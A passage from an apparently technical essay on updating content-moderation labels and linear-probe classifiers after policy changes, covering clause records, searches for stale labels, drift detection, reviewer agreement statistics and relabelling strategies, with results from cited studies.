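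The conversion is only as accurate as the clause records, and people agree less about clauses than about categories. In the study by Ruggeri and colleagues, the two labellers who recorded clauses chose different ones for 115 of 200 sentences, though in 66 of those cases they agreed on whether the sentence was subjective. Such disagreements do no harm while the policy is unchanged, but a split can send the two clauses to different categories, which makes one labeller's converted label wrong. Telling an injury from a threat is presumably easier than choosing among 12 signs of subjectivity, but a team should still have an expert check a random sample of the converted labels.

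Clause records also can't supply a distinction missing from the old policy. Version 1 had no exemption for medical and educational images, so no labeller recorded whether it applied. The records identify the 2,000 Adult nudity examples that need checking, but they can't determine the new label for any of them. Some examples may have a recorded reason that helps, such as "anatomy diagram". A platform would be better off if it had stored visual facts (drawing or photograph, medical setting or not) instead of categories.

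### Searching when the records are missing

A language model could fill in missing clause records, but current results suggest using its answers only to sort the queue. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested whether two systems could name the exact rule that a post breaks, using community rules and Facebook's hate speech policy, and neither came close to perfect. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply a supplied policy, models often matched a keyword without checking the scope of the rule, or applied an exception that did not hold. They could make the second error on Adult nudity, because version 2 adds an exception to that category.

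The alternative is to search the content itself. Keyword search works when the changed clause names things that people write about. If Regulated goods had been widened to include tobacco, searching for brand names in captions and in text within images would find many tobacco adverts. A keyword search for nude drawings would find very few, because most have no caption that mentions nudity.

Similarity search handles images better. The team collects a few dozen nude drawings in different styles, computes an embedding for each, and ranks the old negatives by how close their embeddings are. Large databases usually speed this up with an approximate index, which can miss some neighbours. *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search* (2026) found that an index can meet its average target and still perform much worse for some groups of queries, so it might find the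 pencil sketches and miss the cartoons. A label set is small enough that the team can skip the index and compare each query with every old negative. With 18,000 old negatives and 4,096 numbers per embedding, one query takes about 74 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

Scores from the old probe are another easy way to find examples to review, because the negatives that the Adult nudity probe scored highest are the posts most like known nudity. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the general technique, in which software computes a trust score for each example-label pair and people review the least trusted pairs. But these methods look for labels that clash with the rest of the data, and a policy change can make consistent labels wrong. Under version 1, every nude drawing was correctly labeled 0. If the training set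 contained many of them, the old probe will have learned to score them low, and they will be near the bottom of a list ranked by score.

Each method misses different posts, so it makes sense to combine their results. Once reviewers have confirmed some positives, the team can also fit a temporary probe on them, review the posts it scores highest, add the new labels and repeat. Lawyers search for evidence this way and call it technology-assisted review. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) reports that it has consistently been measured as more accurate than simple keyword search.

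In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) ran such a loop on about 161,000 news articles, using logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. For one topic that occurred in about 1 article in 400, the loop found every relevant article within the first 6,400 it went through. Finding the last few positives can take far more review. On a harder topic, one run under a strict stopping rule went through more than 150,000 articles.

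### CaseLaw: a search tied to a real policy domain

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, gives the most detailed account of a search like this. It describes a moderation system without a classifier in the usual sense. A model called NoteCap condenses each post into a structured description that quotes the riskiest passages word for word, and a second model turns the description into an embedding. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 past decisions. Each retrieved case that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, a person decides. To adopt a new policy, moderators change labels in the library without changing either model.

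Each case record has six parts: the original post, its structured description, its embedding, its label, the rationale for the decision, and the minimum similarity at which the case counts as a vote. Because the record has no clause identifier, moderators have to search for the affected cases when a policy changes. They look for cases similar to a batch of example posts, run a keyword search for the main people or subjects of the rule, and inspect the results. They then correct labels and rationales, and the system keeps a versioned list of the affected cases.

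Lu and colleagues tested the system on MFO-RedNotes, a data set they built from 50,000 posts about relations between men and women. Twenty moderators rated each post as safe or as low, medium or high risk, according to how strongly it set the sexes against each other. A revision then narrowed the policy by adding four exemptions, including one for factual statements about one individual and one for constructive advice. Posts that met an exemption moved to a lower risk level, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts (20%) while their content stayed the same.

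The figures below are percentages averaged over the four risk levels. Precision (the share of a method's answers for a level that are correct) is listed first, followed by recall (the share of posts at that level that the method finds).

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with updated library | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also retrieves examples | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
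| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Language model with examples from the old library | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
| Language model with the policy but no examples | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points and the fine-tuned model lost more than ten. But Lu and colleagues never state that they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, and its results look like those of a model still applying the old policy. If about 77% of its answers matched the old labels and a fifth of the labels then changed, about 61% of its answers would still be correct on posts whose labels stayed the same. A few old mistakes would match the new labels by luck, for a total of at most about 66%. The reported recall is 65.6%. This calculation is rough because it treats average recall as accuracy. The revised policy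 may also be harder to apply, since the model that received the policy but no examples lost about four points too.

So the comparison can't show that editing a library of examples works better than retraining a classifier on the same corrected labels. This matters for a team with probes, because probes are quick to refit. The results do support the claim that a system can stay about as accurate after a policy change if its stored labels are updated to match.

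The experiment also did not measure what share of the affected cases the similarity and keyword searches would have found on their own. The moderators had marked all 50,000 posts for whether an exemption applied and why, so the researchers already knew which labels had to change.

### Estimating what the search missed

A platform can estimate this for its own data by checking a random sample of the posts that the search left out. For example, when Adult nudity is widened to cover drawings, the category has 18,000 old negatives. These are the 13,000 posts with no violation and 5,000 with another label. The 5,000 are included because version 1 labellers recorded only one category per post. Keyword, similarity and probe-score searches together shortlist 1,500 posts, and reviewers check all of them. They then check 300 random posts from the other 16,500 and find no nude drawings.

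Some of the 16,500 posts could still be nude drawings, even though the sample contained none. If a share q of them were, the chance of finding none in n random posts would be about (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With n = 300, the upper limit is 1% at 95% confidence, so up to about 165 of the 16,500 may be nude drawings that still have the wrong label.

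Whether 165 missed drawings is a lot depends on how many the search found. Lewis and colleagues distinguish elusion, the share of unreviewed items that are relevant, from recall, the share of relevant items that the search found. If the shortlist contained 40 nude drawings, elusion of 1% would mean the search had found only 40 of 205, a recall of about 20%. The probe would then train on 40 drawings labelled as violations and 165 labelled as permitted.

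Even if the old negatives contained 50 nude drawings and the shortlist had missed all of them, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 40% of the time. A sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to 0.1%, or about 16 posts, but it would take twice as much reviewing as the shortlist did.

The limit holds only if the team runs the check once. Legal reviewers commonly search until they stop finding relevant documents, check a random sample, and resume searching if the sample contains anything relevant. Lewis and colleagues point out that repeating this until a sample contains nothing relevant biases the result, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If 1% of the remaining posts were drawings, one check would pass about 5% of the time, and at least one of three would pass about 14% of the time. A team that expects to need up to three checks can divide the 5% by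 three in advance. The limit then becomes about 4.1/n, or 225 posts for a sample of 300.

A more direct test of recall uses a random sample of known positives, chosen before the search starts. Lewis and colleagues calculate that finding all of 14 such positives, or 45 of 50, is enough to claim a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Such a sample is hard to collect for rare content. If 50 of the 18,000 old negatives are nude drawings, someone would have to label about 5,000 random posts to collect 14 of them. Mixing 50 nude drawings from another source into the pool and counting how many reach the shortlist takes less labeling, but it is a weaker test. If many don't reach it, the search has almost certainly missed real ones too. Finding all 50 is weaker evidence of good recall, since the platform's own drawings may look quite different.

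## Detecting categories and labels that have gone stale

A team can trace affected labels once it knows that the policy has changed. But sometimes the first sign of trouble is that reviewers reject more and more of a probe's flags, and nobody knows why. The probe may be stale, meaning that it no longer matches the current policy, but rejections can also rise when the policy hasn't changed.

### Four causes of the same symptom

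Four kinds of change can make a probe disagree with reviewers. The company may have rewritten the policy text. It may have changed the guidance to labellers (the training, worked examples and internal notes on how to apply the text) while the text stayed the same. Users may be posting different content. Or engineers may have updated the monitored model, so that the same post now produces different activations. Each cause has a test that holds the other three fixed:

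| Suspected cause | What the team varies | What it keeps fixed | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Old text for half the reviewers, new text for the other half | Posts and guidance | The two groups choose different labels |
| Guidance | Old guidance for half the reviewers, current guidance for the other half | Posts and policy text | The two groups choose different labels |
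| Content | An old batch of posts and a recent batch | Text, guidance, model and probe | The probe's error rates differ between batches |
| Monitored model | The model before and after its update | Posts, labels, probe weights and threshold | The probe's error rates differ between models |

The first two tests don't use the probe, so a model update can't affect them. Some difference between the groups is normal, so the team should assign reviewers to groups at random and check how often reviewers within a group disagree. If nobody archived the old guidance, the team can mix old posts into today's queue and compare the new labels with the originals.

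The model test is a sensible first step because it needs no new labels. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes trained on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and scored the same labelled prompts again. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. AUROC fell by that much in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. In a smaller check, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the labels were still good.

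A probe's false positive rate can rise sharply while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with published updates. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. A team can detect this by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many are flagged. Comparing activations is less informative, because a measured change in a model's representation doesn't by itself mean that a probe has stopped working (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

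The best evidence on changes in content comes from language models rather than probes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, when words such as "gammon" changed meaning, in that case from a food to a political insult. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts. GPT-4o's F1 score on them fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

Much of that fall may reflect a drop in the share of hateful posts, which also affects F1. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post in any year, yet its F1 on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it labelled every post non-hateful, the hateful share of the test posts must have fallen from about 50% to about 30%. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 0.63, even with unchanged error rates. A content test should therefore compare miss rates and false positive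 rates, not F1. Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning. For 6 of the 20 models, the classifications changed more than 10% of the time.

In 2017 Facebook wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous, but it failed to transfer that guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. In 2021 a moderator removed an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, and a second moderator agreed. Facebook found the mistake only after the user appealed to the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of its content decisions. Facebook said it could not determine how many other posts it had wrongly removed. The Board recommended that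 Facebook exclude the resulting errors from its classifiers' training data where necessary.

Updating a language model that does the labelling can have the same effect as a change in guidance. Pinterest calls this "labeler drift" in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) and keeps the labelling model's version fixed where it can.

### Why monitoring content alone cannot reveal a policy change

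Many companies run automatic monitors that raise an alarm when incoming data looks different. Let X be a post and Y its correct label. A change in the distribution of posts, P(X), is called virtual drift, and a change in the correct label for a given post, P(Y | X), is called real drift. A policy revision is real drift because it changes the correct labels, even if the posts stay the same.

A monitor of inputs computes some statistic T from a batch of posts and raises an alarm if T exceeds a limit t. If P(X) is the same under both versions of the policy, then so is the distribution of T:

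P(T > t | version 1) = P(T > t | version 2)

The monitor therefore raises an alarm exactly as often after the revision as it would have without one. Replacing T with the probe's scores or its uncertainty doesn't help, because the probe computes those from the posts too. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this result for models that rank shares, showing that no combination of scores computed from the inputs beats chance when only the right answers change. The revision in the CaseLaw experiment was a change of this kind.

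*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) simulated two kinds of drift, shifts in the inputs and changes in the labeling rule. A detector that used only inputs found the input shifts but missed every rule change. Detectors based on a model's errors could find rule changes, but they also raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted. Confusing the two can waste labels. In one simulation, retraining after an input shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.002.

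Users may react to a new rule by posting differently. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that such a mixture of real and virtual drift can be detected without labels. But the monitor would be detecting the users' reaction, and it would not show which old labels had become wrong.

### Checks on the records

A team with clause records can run four checks whenever a new policy version takes effect, without reviewing any posts.

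| Check | What to look for | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn clauses | Labels that cite a clause no longer in the policy | Convert the labels or review the posts |
| Orphaned probes | Probes with no clause in force | Retire the probe |
| Empty clauses | Clauses in force that no label cites | Collect examples if a probe should cover the clause |
| Old reviews | Examples last reviewed before a relevant clause changed | Add them to the review queue |

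The queries should use clause versions as well as identifiers. Once version 2 extends C-031 (nudity) to drawings, a search for empty clauses by identifier alone would find 2,000 examples and pass the clause, even though none of them is a drawing. A search for examples reviewed under the new wording would find none. The check for orphaned probes should also look for probes whose category no longer exists. Otherwise it would miss the Violence probe, whose category is gone after the split but whose clauses are all still in force.

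A gun advert last reviewed under version 1 is still correctly labelled if no relevant clause has changed in substance since then, so an old review date alone does not make a label stale. For examples labelled "no violation", though, any new or widened clause is relevant.

Unused clauses are common even in an up-to-date policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two language models cited rules from Bluesky's policy to support their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Neither model cited about 40% of the 177 rules. Many of those rules set out general principles rather than specific violations, so a platform would not need a probe for each one.

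A monthly count of how often reviewers apply each exemption would be an easy way to check their guidance. If the count for an exemption drops to zero in the month a new review tool launches, someone should check whether the tool includes that exemption. Facebook might have found its missing guidance this way in 2018, if its moderators were recording exemptions.

### Checks on behaviour

A team can detect when reviewers have begun to apply a clause differently, which records can't show, by having reviewers label a random sample of posts each week. The sample includes posts above and below the probe's threshold, and reviewers label them under the current policy text without seeing the probe's scores. If disagreement with the probe rises, one of the four causes is responsible.

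The team should calculate disagreement separately for each category, because an overall average can hide a problem in a small category. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors for attacks on identity groups and for missed toxic comments detected risks that a monitor of overall changes in the text did not.

**Successful appeals.** Platforms already have labels from appeals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, assuming every reversal corrected a real mistake.

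That minimum counts only reversals made under the same policy version as the removal. Reversals made under a later version are worth counting separately because they identify labels that were right when assigned but are now stale. If these reversals are concentrated in Adult nudity and most concern medical images, the team knows to review that category's labels on medical images.

Some categories always produce more disputes than others. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a case where moderators had taken opposing actions. Trolling was more common in disputed cases, and spam in undisputed ones. So it is better to compare a category's reversal rate with its own past rate than with the rates of other categories.

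Labels in some categories also take longer to be reversed than others. On Bluesky, the median time from a post's creation to the reversal of its label was 21 hours for self-harm and more than six weeks for spam, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). A comparison between months is fair only if each month's decisions have had the same amount of time to be reversed.

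If few appeals succeed, that may only be because the people who hear them have the same outdated guidance as the people who removed the posts, as happened in the Öcalan case.

**A growing "other" category** may mean that the policy lacks a category, or that existing categories overlap so much that reviewers avoid choosing between them. The EU's database of moderation decisions seems to have the second problem. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) used a language model to match the terms of 31 online services to the database's 17 categories. The catch-all category received 21.4% of the matches, often alongside a specific category. The model was unreliable on the catch-all, but the overlap is also visible in the official list, which puts age restrictions and prohibited goods under the catch-all despite having separate categories for protecting minors and for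 prohibited products. Reading a sample of "other" posts should show which problem a platform has.

A table of one reviewer's labels against another's shows which categories they confuse. If reviewers swap two categories in both directions and the platform treats both the same way, the distinction may not be worth keeping. If the platform penalizes them differently, the boundary needs a clearer definition. One category may also lie almost entirely inside another. In the EU database, 18 of the 19 passages that Ranucci and colleagues' model matched to "cyber violence against women" also matched "cyber violence".

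The table below gives the revision each pattern suggests. These suggestions are inferences from how categories work, and nobody appears to have tested them as rules.

| Pattern | Suggested revision |
|---|---|
| A category contains two recognisable kinds of content with very different error rates or penalties | Split |
| Reviewers swap two categories in both directions, and the penalties are the same | Merge |
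| Nearly every example of one category also fits another | Merge |
| Successful appeals in a category concern one kind of content, such as medical images | Redefinition, probably a new exemption |
| Reviewers disagree about whether content breaks the rule at all | Redefinition |
| "Other" fills up with posts on one topic | New category, or a wider definition of an existing one |

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

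Two reviewers who label at random will still agree on some posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers on the invented platform label 100 posts for Adult nudity:

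| | Reviewer B: violation | Reviewer B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: violation | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Reviewer A: no violation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 40 = 75 posts, so p_o = 0.75. The chance that both would say "violation" is 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, and the chance that both would say "no violation" is 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so p_e = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

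Low kappa between trained reviewers suggests an unclear clause, since each of them has to fill the gap in the wording with personal judgement. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated parts, reports that Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, rose from 0.018 to 0.454 as researchers refined their guidelines. It increased sharply after they specified which topics counted. One labeller was also inconsistent, particularly towards the end of each batch, so tired or careless reviewers can lower agreement too. A team can tell the difference by clarifying the clause and having the same reviewers label a fresh sample. If agreement doesn't improve, the wording probably wasn't the main problem.

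Kappa measures how well reviewers agree with each other, so it can be high even when their labels don't match the policy. Suppose two reviewers who learned version 1 label another 100 images. They both flag 48, both pass 48, and split on 4, which gives a kappa of 0.92. If 20 of the 48 flagged images are anatomy illustrations, which version 2 exempts, both reviewers have mislabeled a fifth of the sample. Independent mistakes would often cause disagreement, so high agreement on wrong labels suggests that the reviewers are following the same outdated guidance. To detect this, the team needs a third set of labels from a policy expert who works from the current text.

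Kappa should be calculated for each category. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses a version of kappa for more than two labellers and reports an average of 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams on the same set of tweets. Kappa should also be calculated for each month or batch. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites a labelling project in three African languages in which agreement declined visibly from batch to batch, a trend that a single figure for the whole project would hide.

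Kappa is misleading when violations are rare. If two reviewers both pass 96 of 100 posts and each flags 2 that the other passes, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. *TRACE* (2026) had this problem with a set of labels where 98.1% fell into one class, so it relied mainly on raw agreement. A moderation team gets a more useful kappa from a sample with plenty of flagged and borderline posts than from random traffic.

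### Detecting drift with few labels

A few dozen labels per category can reveal a large change. Suppose reviewers normally disagree with a probe on 5% of sampled posts. With 50 labels a week, 7 or more disagreements would occur by chance in only about 1% of weeks. If the true rate rose to 15%, a single week's sample would reach 7 about 64% of the time. Smaller changes take longer to find, and a running average helps:

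Z_t = λd_t + (1 − λ)Z_(t−1)

Here d_t is this week's disagreement rate and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A small λ gives more weight to past weeks, so a modest but persistent rise builds up while random variation tends to cancel out.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) combines this kind of average with a rule for choosing what to label. Part of the labelling budget goes to regions where the model has recently made large errors, and the rest goes to regions that nobody has checked for a while. A moderation team could similarly divide its reviews between suspect and neglected categories. The method was built to predict numbers, and its real-world test used British electricity prices, so its performance on policy categories is unknown. A sample that favours suspect categories also overstates the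 disagreement rate for the whole platform.

When Oda's simulated labels arrived 1,000 posts late, the detector found rule changes 1,000 posts later. A monitor that depends on appeals will therefore detect rule changes later than one based on weekly reviews.

Some methods reduce labelling by collecting extra labels only when the inputs appear to have changed. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) does this for network traffic. It labelled 0.083% of the traffic instead of 0.1%, with almost the same F1 score (0.893 against 0.897). This approach is poorly suited to policy changes, because the inputs may not change at all, and no extra labels would then be collected. A moderation team is better off with a fixed minimum number of reviews for every category, and extra reviews whenever the policy or the guidance changes.

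## Relabelling old examples and labelling new ones

The invented platform can use clause records to sort most of its Violence posts, but 600 posts have no record. If it can pay for 600 new labels, it could have reviewers go back to those posts and decide which show a graphic injury and which contain a threat. Alternatively, it could leave them labelled Violence, which still narrows each post to two categories, and have reviewers label 600 recent posts under version 2. That would produce a larger label set, but 600 of its examples would stay ambiguous.

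### Spending a fixed budget after a split

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, studied whether to relabel old examples or label new ones when training image classifiers. Data set maintainers had done both. When the makers of Mapillary, a collection of street photographs, refined its classes, they relabelled the old photographs. The makers of Argoverse, a data set for self-driving cars, labelled new material instead.

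Lin and colleagues divided each of three data sets into two periods and gave the images from the first period coarse labels. They then added a fixed number of fine labels, either to new images or to the old ones. For comparison, they trained a network on fine labels for both periods, which takes twice as many. The scores below are percentages, showing average accuracy for the first two data sets and average overlap between predicted and correct image regions for Mapillary.

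| Data set | Classes before and after | Images per period | Label new images | Relabel old images | Fine labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 20, then 100 | 10,000 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 71.3 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 123, then 810 | 50,000 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| Mapillary | 66, then 116 | 2,500 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 31.7 |

The two strategies performed similarly. With 9,000 Mapillary photographs per period, relabelling scored slightly higher than labelling new images (35.0 against 34.1). The researchers still recommend labelling new images in every case, because the old images remain available for training with their coarse labels. On iNaturalist, labelling new images gives a team 100,000 images to train on, compared with 50,000 if it relabels the old ones.

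This recommendation assumes that both kinds of label cost the same and that new images cost nothing to find. The second assumption is poor in moderation, where violations are rare. If 1 post in 1,000 is violent, 600 random recent posts will contain fewer than one violent post on average, whereas nearly all of the 600 old posts are violent. The platform could sample recent posts that the old Violence probe flagged. If half of those flags were correct, 600 labels would yield 300 violent posts. But the sample would contain none of the violence that the old probe misses, so the new probes might miss it too.

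Recent posts are still worth labelling if users' language or images have changed since the platform built its label set. But when a category is split, I expect most moderation teams to get more from relabelling old examples, because someone has already done the hard work of finding the violations.

### Learning from an old label without replacing it

A classifier can also learn from the old label as it stands. Suppose version 2 had split Violence into three categories: Graphic injury, Threats and Praise of violence. An old Violence post should then belong to one of the three, so the classifier's probabilities for them should add up to 1. Lin and colleagues turned this into a training penalty:

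L = −ln( Σ_c M(i, c) p_c )

Here i is the old label, M is the crosswalk, and p_c is the classifier's probability for new category c. Because M(i, c) is 0 for every category that the old label rules out, the sum includes only the possible ones. For one old Violence post, a softmax classifier might give these probabilities:

| | Graphic injury | Threats | Praise of violence | Other violations | No violation |
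|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Possible under the old label | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| After conditioning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of the three possible categories add up to 0.50, so the penalty is −ln 0.50, or about 0.69. Training lowers the penalty by moving probability away from "other violations" and "no violation".

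The penalty depends only on the sum, so swapping the probabilities for Graphic injury and Praise of violence would not change the penalty. Each training step also gives the largest boost to whichever possible category already has the highest probability, which reinforces the classifier's current prediction, right or wrong. The classifier therefore needs some fully labelled examples of each new category to learn the difference between them.

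Lin and colleagues also used guessed labels. They trained a classifier on the newly labelled images, had it guess fine labels for the old images, and trained a second classifier on both. The old labels helped to clean up the guesses in two ways:

- **Filtering** discards a guess that the old label rules out. In the example, the most probable answer is "no violation", which is impossible for a Violence post, so the post gets no guessed label.
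- **Conditioning** sets the impossible categories to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. The last row of the table shows the result, and the guess becomes Graphic injury.

On iNaturalist, these methods nearly made up for the missing fine labels:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Newly labelled images only | 73.64 |
| Plus old images, through a separate output layer for the old classes | 82.98 |
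| Plus old images, through summed probabilities | 83.62 |
| Summed probabilities and conditioned guesses | 84.34 |
| Fine labels for all images | 84.51 |

The last row isn't a strict upper limit, because that network did not use the coarse classes in training. In a longer experiment with four successive sets of classes, the best combination of methods reached 85.3%, compared with 84.6% with fine labels throughout.

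Partial labels gave no such advantage on Mapillary, where summed probabilities scored 31.04 and the separate output layer scored 31.05. Mapillary's revision both split and merged classes, but the researchers assigned each new class a single old parent, so their crosswalk could not represent a merge. They suggest this is why summing did not help.

That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because each Mapillary score comes from a single training run and fine labels for every photograph would have added only 0.7 points. The researchers also left out the roughly 0.3% of pixels whose old label didn't match the assigned parent, which should have limited the damage from merges. They could do this only because Mapillary had already relabelled those photographs. A platform can avoid the single-parent problem with a crosswalk that lets a new category have several old sources, like the one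 for Regulated goods.

Two adjustments are needed for moderation. Summing assumes that each post belongs to exactly one category, but a post can contain both an injury and a threat. With separate probes, the old label Violence means that at least one of the new categories applies:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)

For scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, this gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.50. The formula treats the three categories as independent, and the team would have to train the three probes together. Lin and colleagues did not test this variant.

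Partial labels also work poorly for widened categories. Under version 2, each of the 13,000 "no violation" examples could be either "no violation" or Adult nudity. If the platform gave them all partial labels, the nudity probe would lose them as negatives, although nearly all of them are permitted. The platform would do better to search for the nude drawings and keep the rest as negatives.

### When the old examples are gone

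Some platforms can't relabel old posts because they have deleted them. Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, studied class splits under that restriction, using models that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They allowed partial splits, so "bird" and "frog" might become separate classes while cats and dogs stay in "animal".

Without the old images, the only record of the old classes is the old model. A common technique, called distillation, trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on new images. After a split, this would penalise correct answers, such as "bicycle" for an image the old model labels "vehicle". Muralidhara and colleagues therefore add the new model's probabilities for "vehicle" and "bicycle" before comparing them with the old model's output. This is the same summing as before, except that the target is the old model's output instead of a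 stored label. Their method outperformed earlier techniques for learning classes in stages.

A platform could similarly use its old Violence probe to train probes for the new violence categories. If the old probe gives a recent post a score of 0.9, training would push the combined probability of the new categories towards 0.9. The new probes would also learn the old probe's mistakes. The approach fails for redefinitions too, because if a nudity policy that allowed drawings now prohibits them, a new probe trained on the old one's scores would still learn to pass them.

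*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of changes, including merges and partial redefinitions. The system keeps the image encoder frozen. It uses the difference between the old and new text definitions, along with a few images labelled under the new ones, to estimate how likely each image is to need a different answer. Small trainable components change the model's output where that probability is high, and training preserves the old behaviour elsewhere.

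The system needs the text definition because labelled images don't show how the new categories relate to the old ones, for example that one category has become two. It also needs a few labelled images, which show part of the visual boundary between the new categories, because the definition may not show where that boundary lies. The system balanced learning new definitions with keeping valid knowledge better than ordinary fine-tuning or changing the text prompt did. This supports concentrating relabelling on examples near the changed boundary.

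### Do these results apply to probes?

Refitting a probe changes only the probe's weights, while the activations stay the same. Most of the results from Lin and colleagues come from networks whose features changed during training. They also ran a version with frozen features, which is much closer to a probe:

| Data set | Images per period | Label new images | Relabel old images | Fine labels for all |
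|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 24.13 | 24.70 | 27.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 33.74 | 33.69 | 36.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 52.64 | 52.60 | 53.79 |
| iNaturalist | 50,000 | 50.82 | 54.60 | 54.08 |

Relabelling old examples did about as well as labelling new ones on CIFAR-100 and nearly four points better on iNaturalist. The reason for the iNaturalist gap is unclear. Fine labels for all 100,000 images did no better than relabelling 50,000, which suggests that the frozen features limited accuracy more than the number of labels did.

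Frozen features also remove one of the main benefits of keeping old labels. On iNaturalist, adding a separate output layer for the old classes raised accuracy by more than nine points. That layer has its own weights, so it can help with the new classes only by improving the features both layers share, which is impossible when those features are frozen. Summed probabilities and guessed labels could still help a probe, since they train the weights that score the new categories, but how much is unknown. A team using probes therefore can't assume that partial labels will come within 0.2 points of full relabelling.

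These experiments offer only suggestive evidence about probes on large language models, because their frozen features came from fairly small image networks trained to separate only 20 or 123 coarse classes. Such a network can discard details that distinguish two species in the same group. A large language model learns from much broader data, so its activations probably contain more of the information needed to identify a new policy category.

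*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that frozen activations can support a new clause. Sandoval and Topcu left the weights of three existing safety classifiers unchanged and used linear probes on each classifier's activations to estimate whether its verdict conflicted with a written policy. The system then reversed verdicts that were probably wrong.

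Two of the classifiers had never learned the policy's clause that forbids an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On one data set, those classifiers caught violations of this clause about 12 percentage points less often than violations of familiar clauses. The probes reduced the gap to 1.8 points or less. On another data set, the probes caught more violations of the new clause but left a larger gap. All the training labels followed the new policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether relabelling old examples is better than labelling new ones.

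### Who should relabel

Policy experts understand a new clause best, but there are few of them. Ordinary reviewers can label more posts once they have learned the new guidance. A language model can label the whole set quickly from the text of the clause, but its errors may be systematic.

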